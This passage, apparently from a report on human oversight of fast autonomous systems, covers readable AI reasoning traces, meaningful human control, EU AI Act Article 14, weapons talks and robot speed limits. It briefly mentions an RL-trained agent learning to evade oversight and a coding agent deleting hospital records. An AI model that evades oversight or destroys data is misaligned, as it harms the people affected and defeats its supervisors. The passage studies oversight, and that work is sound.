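
The weakness of this approach is that the software can colour only the objects it recognises. Uber's test car in Tempe never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. A display that highlighted only pedestrians would not have highlighted her, which would have made the system's mistake harder for the supervisor to catch. Showing an ordinary camera picture next to the processed one gives the supervisor a way to check for such mistakes.

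### Reasoning that people can read but not follow

With a language model, the translation may be into words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it to find out why the model did something. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones.

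Researchers took reasoning that two models had written about simple school mathematics problems. To test whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it, and asked them to pick that one.

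Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody got even half of the 50 questions right, and those who took longer did no better. Even the most popular answer was right for only about 40 per cent of the questions.

One of the problems, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, shows why this is so hard. The model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters," and this text changed when the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was removed. Most readers would probably guess that it depends on the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the model didn't need that sentence because it could still find the distance in the problem itself.

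The example also shows that the test can miss sentences a model uses, because it identifies only those the model can't do without or replace from elsewhere. Not every supervisor needs to know these links. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to see whether it plans to delete files can spot the plan without knowing which sentence led to it. Finding out which web page or instruction gave the agent the idea is harder, because the explanation that seems natural to her may be wrong.

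### Expecting a machine to behave like a person

People tend to fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about people. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Pepper, a robot with a head, two arms and large eyes. Pepper's camera covers only 54.4 degrees. At one metre, that is a strip about 1.03 metres wide (2 × tan 27.2°), so a robot that keeps its head still in front of a 1.8-metre table may miss more than two-fifths of its length.

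Wang and colleagues asked 41 people to assemble a model aeroplane from parts on a table in front of a robot. Participants asked the robot to hand over each part they thought it could see, and said they would fetch the others themselves. They judged correctly whether the robot could see a part 66 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When a headset showed them virtual blocks on the table marking the edges of the robot's view, they were right 95 per cent of the time.

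Participants were about as confident without the blocks (5.7 out of 7) as with them (5.9). A supervisor with the wrong idea of what a robot can see may therefore feel no need to check. Participants always saw the blocks after the simpler designs, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right.

When the headset drew deeper eye sockets onto the robot's face, accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Participants may have imagined looking out through such sockets themselves. If so, a human-like body can help people predict a robot, provided its features match what the robot can do.

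People make similar mistakes with machines that use language fluently. A person who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers, so people who see a language model do the first are likely to trust it with the second. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people judged where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These judgements followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance didn't always match them. Where mistakes are serious, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had led them to trust it with questions it got wrong.

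The models in that study, such as GPT-4, are now old. Newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes, but they may not be easier to predict. If failures become rarer without becoming more human-like, a supervisor has fewer chances to learn where they occur.

Teaching people how AI differs from them may not be enough. Korteling and colleagues note that training probably does little to correct ingrained biases. In the Volvo test-track experiment, advance instructions didn't prevent the crashes. Marking a limit where the person is looking, like the blocks on the table, may work better than explaining it beforehand.

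### Does judging harm take a vulnerable body?

Some researchers think the difference in bodies affects more than the information available. According to theories of *embodied cognition*, people think with the help of their bodies as well as their brains. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that bodily feelings guide decisions. In his account, someone who considers a dangerous option feels a trace of the fear or pain they associate with it, and rejects the option before working through all the consequences. He and Kingson Man later proposed building robots that have to keep their own fragile bodies intact, so that something like feelings would guide them.

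Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, made a related argument about weapons in 2013. He wrote that machines should not have power over human life and death because they lack both morality and mortality. On this view, a human supervisor contributes her knowledge of what it is to be hurt as well as a second opinion.

One argument that a person can supervise such a machine is that a supervisor needs only reliable information about consequences. Korteling and colleagues describe the prevailing view among AI scientists that intelligence is a matter of information and computation, whatever the physical material. They don't apply this view to supervision, but it extends to it easily. People can't feel a dangerous dose of radiation as it happens, yet they work safely around reactors because instruments measure it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, arguing that vulnerability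 can distort judgement. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had to decide while believing that a missile was coming towards them.

Experiments give each side some support. In 1997, Damasio and his colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy participants began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, and avoided it before they could explain why. Patients with damage to a part of the brain that links feelings to decisions showed no such reaction, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad. But Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that participants usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. That makes it less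 certain that the feelings came before the knowledge.

*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) tests the argument more directly by studying people born unable to feel pain. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But they gave lower ratings than others when they watched videos of injuries with the victim's visible and audible reactions removed. Information can apparently replace personal experience to a large extent, and experience matters most when the information is incomplete.

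This suggests that hearing someone shout may help a remote supervisor more than seeing another map. But her physical experience is a poor guide to kinds of harm that no one has felt physically. If an AI agent is about to corrupt a hospital's database, she has to work out how that would affect patients, and having felt pain herself won't help her much.

### Deciding at a distance

Operators may also care less about danger when they are far from it. Musicant and colleagues mention the concern that remote drivers, who feel no physical connection to the car, may become morally detached from what it does.

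Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s give some reason to believe that people harm others more readily from a distance. He told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. About 65 per cent went to the highest voltage when the victim was in another room, but only 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a shock plate themselves. In a study by Rutchick and colleagues (2017), participants who believed they were operating a machine that killed ladybirds killed more of them from a remote location than from the same room.

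Drone crews are a partial counterexample. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of US Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in both groups. Drone pilots may be thousands of kilometres away, but they sometimes watch a person for days before an attack and then see the result on camera. The work affects many of them, though this doesn't show that they make the same decisions as they would if they were there.

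Neither kind of evidence fits supervision very closely. Milgram's participants obeyed a man who stood beside them, and moving the victim closer also let them see and hear more of the victim. Distance in kilometres may matter less than how much of the outcome the operator sees. If so, a supervisor in the next building who looks at a column of incident numbers could be more detached than a drone pilot on another continent.

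### Predictive displays and touch feedback

Engineers can't remove the delay entirely, but they can give the operator a *predictive display*, which estimates where the vehicle is now from its last known position and speed and draws it there on top of the delayed image. Some versions also account for the steering and braking commands the operator has just sent.

In Brudnak's experiment with a 500-millisecond delay, such a display made drivers 29 per cent faster than with the delay alone and cut their deviation from the path by 35 per cent. They were still about 10 per cent slower than with no delay (0.70 × 1.29 = 0.90) and strayed about 60 per cent further from the path (2.48 × 0.65 = 1.61). The display therefore recovered about two-thirds of the lost speed and three-fifths of the lost accuracy.

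Musicant and colleagues found no benefit from the predictive display at a delay of 150 milliseconds, probably because a delay that short had impaired driving only slightly. Drivers with the display braked harder in one left turn. The display showed no prediction while the car stood still, and the prediction suddenly reappeared ahead of the car when it moved off.

Graf and colleagues added the path along which the car would brake to a stop if the connection failed. In their simulator, with a delay of 400 milliseconds and a speed limit of 15 km/h, 32 participants hit 0.74 fewer cones on average with this display. They also reported a slightly lower workload and stopped about half a metre further from a stop line. The cone result is fairly weak because it is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the display could not make things worse. On the second of two lane changes,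 however, drivers strayed 16 centimetres further from the ideal path with the display.

The design also assumes that the operator reacts within 115 milliseconds, less than half the time most people need to press a button when a light comes on. If she takes one second, a car moving at 15 km/h travels 3.7 metres further than the display allows for.

Predictive displays have a more basic limit for supervision, which is that they predict only how the car moves. A child who has stepped into the road since the last picture doesn't appear on the screen. The displays make steering easier, which is mostly what the experiments measured, but they do little to help a supervisor notice something new unless easier steering leaves her more attention for the road.

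Touch feedback has the best results with robot arms. A surgeon who operates through a robot often can't feel how hard its instruments press. Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023) reviewed 56 papers on robotic surgery and found that artificial touch feedback reduced the average force by 0.83 standard deviations. If forces follow a normal distribution, the typical operator with feedback pressed more lightly than about 80 per cent of those without it. Tasks also took less time and succeeded more often. More experienced surgeons generally gained less, perhaps because they had learned to judge the force from how the tissue deforms on the screen.

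Over a slow connection, however, touch feedback can make control worse. The operator feels each contact a moment after it happens. If she pushes back, the robot arm moves when the contact may already be over, and her hand and the arm can start to oscillate. Designers can weaken the feedback or show the force as a coloured bar on the screen. The bar avoids the oscillation but takes some of the visual attention she needs for the rest of the picture.

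## What counts as adequate supervision in law and in theory?

Philosophers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed several tests of whether people have enough influence over a machine, many of them from the debate about weapons. The tests differ in how much they account for a machine's speed, the number of machines one person watches, and the distance between person and machine.

### Meaningful human control

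The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for *meaningful human control* over weapons in 2013. It is a demand that people have enough real influence over a system to answer for what it does. In a 2016 briefing paper for UN talks, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, the group's director, based the idea on two premises. The first is that almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without clearly understanding the situation, doesn't control the weapon in any real sense, which is why the demand specifies "meaningful" control.

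Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, and someone accountable afterwards. The requirement for timeliness covers the intervention window, though they gave no figure in seconds. Article 36 insists on control over *individual attacks*, so distance and duration matter too. A commander who sends a weapon to search one square kilometre for half an hour can find out roughly what is there, but one who sends it to search a whole province for a week can hardly know what they have approved.

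Roff and Moyes also counted work that people do long before an attack as part of control, such as testing the weapon and writing the rules for its use. An operator's ability to step in at the last moment is only one part of control in their account.

### Responding to reasons and tracing back to people

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for actions that come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

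Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A car tracks such a reason if it slows down outside a school because the children coming out might run into the road. If it responds only to a marking on the asphalt, it will drive too fast past a school whose marking has worn off.

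Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand what it can do and what its effects mean morally. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a person supervising an automated car lacks this understanding because they don't know the traffic rules. Knight Capital probably failed the condition too, because on the morning of the trading loss nobody at the firm seems to have understood that a function it had stopped using nine years earlier could still send orders.

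Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene while the machine is acting. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, so nobody can approve or stop it. It can still meet both conditions, because it responds to a reason the car's passengers share (they don't want to hit the dashboard) and engineers who understood the airbag decided when it should inflate. In the 1990s many American airbags inflated hard enough to hold back a grown man without a seat belt, and some killed children and small adults in slow crashes. Nobody could stop later airbags either, but their designers took better account of who might be sitting in front of them.

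A person may also be able to intervene even when both conditions fail. The operator in Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake, but the software she supervised did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

This account's weakness is its reliance on foresight. Engineers can design a system to respond to reasons they have thought of, but a person who can intervene in time may be the only way to make it respond to others. The two conditions also don't depend on the number of machines. One engineer who understands the design can satisfy the tracing condition for one car or ten thousand, even if nobody is watching them.

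### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties to help designers apply the two conditions. They discussed the properties using two examples, an automated car and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car's automation can work, such as motorways in dry weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend it to include the conditions in which the automation ought to work. They compare this to a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be.

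A person and a machine also need compatible models of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. Their models were incompatible in the Volvo experiment, where the drivers who crashed expected the car to steer around the object, but the car left the steering to them.

The property that bears most directly on speed concerns what a supervisor can do, what she may do and what she has to answer for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the ordering from earlier work by Flemisch and others:

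$$\text{ability} \ \geq\ \text{authority} \ \geq\ \text{responsibility}$$

Nobody should have authority over a task they aren't able to perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. Ability includes having enough time. The paper's example is a car that warns its driver only at the last second, which is close to what happened in Tempe. When the alert sounded, the operator had full authority to brake but almost no ability to prevent the collision.

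The same ordering can be applied to numbers, although the paper doesn't do so. The supervisor who received a hundred requests a day from AI agents had time to check only 80, and she can fairly answer for those. If her employer holds her responsible for all hundred, her responsibility exceeds her ability by a quarter, however wide her formal authority is.

The last property is an explicit link between what the machine does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it should be easy to find afterwards which decisions led to a given outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. Meeting it requires careful records, which help people investigate harm after it happens but don't prevent it.

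None of the four properties has a threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral limits of a system's domain will stay blurred, partly because people disagree about morality, and that checking those limits takes deliberation. A designer can use the properties to find a bad arrangement, but would struggle to use them to prove that an arrangement is good enough.

### Three objections

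The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is possible. In a 2018 essay for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she pointed to three kinds of limit. Operators adapt their thinking to the screen and the software, and so tend to defer to the system. The system uses more data than operators could inspect, so they cannot judge the basis of its recommendations. It can also identify and select targets so quickly that there is no time for moral deliberation.

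All three limits are most severe at the moment of attack, so a defender of meaningful human control can reply that people should exercise much of their control earlier. Someone who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes doesn't have to follow its calculations in real time. Earlier control deals fairly well with the lack of time but less well with opacity, because the person who sets the restrictions must also predict what the weapon will do within them. If she can't, the restrictions cap the damage but don't improve the weapon's choice of target.

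Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, questions whether the demand is sound. In a 2023 paper he objected that critics present gaps in responsibility as a problem for autonomous weapons as a class, although the class is very wide. Artillery gives one reason to doubt the demand. A gunner can't call back a shell once she has fired it, yet few people would say that she lacked control over the attack. The demand would rule out most artillery unless her judgement before firing is enough, and if it is enough, it is unclear why a weapon with a computer in it should need more.

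The usual reply is that a gunner picks the target, while a user of an autonomous weapon doesn't. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) cites a description of such weapons as applying force to a general "target profile", so the user doesn't choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Sea mines have had the same feature for more than a century, which seems to support Wood, but states found the general laws of war insufficient for mines and wrote special rules for them. Wood's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to using one standard for every weapon than to setting specific limits on weapons that choose their own targets.

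Some military planners would object that people use these machines because they are fast. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the crew detect it 15 kilometres away, which gives them 50 seconds. If four arrive together and an officer has to approve each shot in turn, she has 12.5 seconds for each, and the gun also needs time to fire. Waiting for her approval could leave too little time to stop a missile from sinking the ship.

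This is a good argument for automatic defence against missiles over open water, where almost nothing else flies at that speed on that course. It doesn't apply to a drone that looks for a vehicle in a town, because the vehicle will often still be there after someone has checked. The argument is harder to answer when an opponent's weapons are also fast, since the side that waits for human approval may lose. That gives both sides a reason to agree on a limit, but they would have trouble verifying it because a software change can remove the approval step without changing the weapon's appearance.

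### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars to separate vehicle rules, such as the UN regulation with its ten-second transition demand. Ordinary share trading isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 wouldn't directly cover most of the accidents described so far, even if they had happened in Europe.

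Several of its clauses bear on time and on the ability to stop a system:

| Part of Article 14 | What it requires | Bearing on time and stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Rules out checking only afterwards, but sets no response time |
| Paragraph 3 | Oversight matches the risk, the level of autonomy and the context | A faster or more independent system should need stronger measures |
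| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers can understand its limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Covers noticing and understanding |
| Paragraph 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Leaves open whether they have time to resist it |
| Paragraph 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can override or reverse its output | Helps only while the output is still reversible |
| Paragraph 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Covers acting, and requires a fallback state |
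| Paragraph 5 | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Puts people in the loop |

Suppose an AI agent screens 5,000 job applications overnight and immediately emails each rejected applicant. The stop button works, but the agent has finished by the time a recruiter arrives in the morning. She can still reverse individual rejections, but checking all the applications at five minutes each would take her about 417 hours. The company could point to a feature for nearly every item in paragraph 4, but whether it satisfies paragraph 1 depends on how much weight a court gives to the word "effectively". The stop button would be far more useful if the agent held its emails until someone had reviewed a sample.

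The Act sets no limit on how many systems or decisions one person may oversee. The biometric rule comes closest, since it fixes the number of people per decision. If a face-recognition system reports 200 matches a day and each check takes three minutes, checking every match twice takes 20 hours of work. The second check helps most when the two people judge separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets through. A reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict will catch fewer false matches. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

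Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### How the Act applies to AI agents

The EU AI Act doesn't define AI agents, so an agent's legal position depends on what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws their actions trigger. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that writes and deploys code usually isn't, even if it runs in hundreds of copies. This is because the Act's categories depend on the field of use and the people affected, not on how fast an agent works or how many copies are running. A customer-service agent can become high-risk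 if its operator connects it to credit decisions.

This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves a gap in supervision. A coding agent that deletes a hospital's records may do more harm than a recruitment tool, yet the developer who runs it may have no duty under Article 14 to supervise it.

For agents that do fall under the article, Nannini and colleagues see particular difficulty with steps that no person approves individually. They also mention the risk that an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to evade oversight. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and the technical standards meant to turn Article 14 into checkable requirements were still confidential drafts, planned for completion by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues therefore infer from the Act's text what a standard would have to contain,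 and the final standards may differ.

Their firmest conclusion is that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace. This resembles the tracing condition, because a person who approved last month's version may not understand this month's. They think a provider should first list everything the agent can do to the outside world, all the data and systems it touches, and everyone it affects. A supervisor needs the same list, if only to know where to look for damage.

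### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the department revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement about using force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander can therefore satisfy the phrase by deciding properly before launch. (Some scholars have developed this idea into "advance directives" for weapons.)

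More concretely, the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion that led to the second Patriot shooting.

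New autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as an operator supervises them. By its definition, that operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is close to requiring that the operator's response time be shorter than the intervention window. But the exemption covers the defensive work that leaves the least time to intervene, and Patriot was doing such work when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Without the senior officials' approval step, ordinary testing would have to show whether the operator can stop the weapon in time, as its designer claims.

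### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, known as the GGE on LAWS (for lethal autonomous weapons systems), drafted elements of a possible agreement. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, people must exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft then lists ways to achieve this:

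- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

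Of the tests compared here, this list gives the fullest account of speed, number and distance. But it doesn't always require anyone to watch. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall may pass if it switches itself off when its time is up. The limits on numbers are also ambiguous. If a commander launches 50 drones and each may attack once, the limit is one attack if it applies to each weapon, or fifty if it applies to the whole operation.

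An earlier draft would have counted weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Article 36 welcomed this in its 2024 comments because it closed a loophole. Without it, an army could argue that a soldier tapping a screen before each shot makes a weapon non-autonomous. The December 2025 draft no longer contained that wording. But according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded on the last day of the talks that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". If states hold to that reading, the definition still covers a weapon that can find and attack targets unaided, even when a soldier taps the screen.

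The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went further than what the experts agreed on. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The passengers may have changed between the moment a commander classes the bus as a target and the moment the weapon strikes. A tank is still military by nature when the weapon arrives, so a delay between human judgement and machine action does less harm.

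The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" in the last week. The new order can be read as allowing control by something other than a person. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked the experts three days before the adoption to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

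States also disagree about what they have accepted. Turkey said for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

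The review conference in Geneva that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. For now, how much supervision a weapon gets depends on general law and each army's own rules.

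### The supervisor who takes the blame

When a rule puts a person in charge of an autonomous system, that person can also be blamed when it fails. In an account published in 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

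One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close a valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. But it was stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, though the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

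The Tempe case fits her description in part. The operator bore some of the blame, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber also contributed, through the one-second pause and the lack of checks on its operators, but in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

Elish wants designers, investigators and courts to assign responsibility according to the control each party actually had, including those who planned the system long before the accident. This agrees with the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility. Dividing responsibility this way is hard when dozens of engineers each made a small decision, and courts may still find it easier to hold the one person at the controls responsible.

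Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, made a similar criticism of Article 14 in a 2025 analysis. For example, the clause on automation bias requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but the Volvo experiment suggests that awareness is a weak defence. If an overseer then misses an error, the clause makes it easy to say that they knew about the risk. Fink's criticism suggests that the companies that build and use a system should have a duty to create conditions in which oversight can work. Article 26 of the Act goes a little way in this direction. It obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't mention workload.

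In a 2022 study, Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments should oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm or contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official who used it.

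Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it. Under the same rule, the employer of the recruiter with 5,000 applications would have to test in advance how many wrongful rejections she catches at the speed and volume she will face.

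The proposal has drawbacks. Tests take months, a software update can make the results obsolete, and people may be more careful in an experiment than in routine work. The proposal also suits a welfare office better than an army, which won't publish how often its operators fail. But an army can run the same test in secret, mixing false alarms with real ones and giving the crew as little time as they would have in combat.

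## Can the speeds of person and machine be brought closer together?

If a test like Green's shows that a supervisor misses most errors at the speed her job requires, her employer can slow the machine down or try to make her faster. Factories have long slowed robots down when people are near, and the rules for doing so include exact numbers.

### A quarter of a metre per second

A fence or sensor normally keeps people away from a moving industrial robot, but someone teaching it a new movement often has to stand within its reach with a portable control unit. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, says in its technical manual that the robot should then move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Such a limit is meant to give people enough time to get out of the way or stop the robot, according to an older version of the international safety standard ISO 10218 quoted in an ABB robot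 manual. The OSHA manual also mentions Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing, when workers first come near the machine.

In half a second, a robot moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres, and one moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre. Braking at the rate assumed earlier for a robot arm adds 3 millimetres for the slow robot and 20 centimetres for the fast one. Someone standing 30 centimetres away can therefore stop the slow robot in time, but the fast one reaches them after 0.15 seconds.

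Half a second is optimistic for someone busy with something else. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, measured how far a robot moved before people detected an unexpected movement and responded to it. The robot got further when it moved faster, when the person's other task was more demanding, when the light was very dim, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp assumed people wouldn't go closer than 20 to 30 centimetres, and recommended a limit of 170 millimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch. At that speed a robot takes about 1.2 seconds to cover 20 centimetres, compared with 0.8 seconds at 250 millimetres per second. Only nine people took part in the main experiment, so the exact limit is uncertain.

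A dead-man switch lets the robot move only while the person holds it down. On the modern three-position version, both letting go and clenching the hand stop the robot, so a startled person doesn't have to find a button. This shortens the last step of the person's response without slowing the robot.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still includes the figure of 250 millimetres per second. A user of Universal Robots' online forum, in the thread *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, quotes it from the new text as the limit for accessible moving parts in the "reduced-speed" function, and asks whether it now applies to every robot that works without a fence. It probably doesn't, because the standard also covers robots that limit the force of a collision or keep their distance from people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares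 the 2011 and 2025 editions and reports that the same speed now also helps define a class of low-risk robots. These robots have arms that weigh at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons (about the weight of 5 kilograms) and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The standard allows their safety controls to be less reliable than those of other robots.

### How far away a person must be

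A robot limited to 250 millimetres per second takes eight times as long over a movement as one at 2 metres per second. Many factories would rather let it run fast while nobody is near and slow or stop it when someone approaches. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a formula for the smallest distance at which this is safe:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table works through an example with assumed values. The robot moves at 2 metres per second towards a person, who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The sensor and controller together take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.2 seconds to stop.

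| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>h</sub> | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) | 0.48 m |
| *S*<sub>r</sub> | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 2 × 0.1 | 0.20 m |
| *S*<sub>s</sub> | The robot's braking distance | 2² / (2 × 10) | 0.20 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.10 m |
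| *Z*<sub>d</sub> | Uncertainty about the person's position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
| *Z*<sub>r</sub> | Uncertainty about the robot's position | About 0.1 mm | 0.00 m |
| *S*<sub>p</sub> | Protective distance | Sum | 1.03 m |

The person's own walking accounts for nearly half of the separation distance, and this remains true with real robots. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, and the person would walk 0.85 metres in that time.

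Published examples can understate the separation distance needed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres, before adding *C* and *Z*<sub>d</sub>, for a robot arm that moves at 5 metres per second and stops within a tenth of a second and 5 centimetres. But an arm braking steadily from that speed to a stop in a tenth of a second would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. The example also allows only 4 milliseconds for the reaction, two cycles of the robot's controller, whereas *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* adds the sensor's response time to the formula.

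This calculation includes no human reaction time, because a sensor detects the approach and the robot slows itself. If a colleague had to see the danger and press a button within half a second, the protective distance in the example would grow from 1.03 to 2.47 metres, and if she were looking away, no distance would be enough. People still supervise the robot by choosing the distance and checking that the sensor works.

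Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tried to reduce lost production. Ordinary laser scanners can't tell a person from a trolley, so the robot slows down for both. Their system recognised people and individual body parts in camera images and let the robot move as fast as the limit for the nearest body part allowed. It shortened the job by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. However, they describe the work as a feasibility study with few participants, not a certified safety system. Recognising a person also takes computing time, which increases the distance the formula requires.

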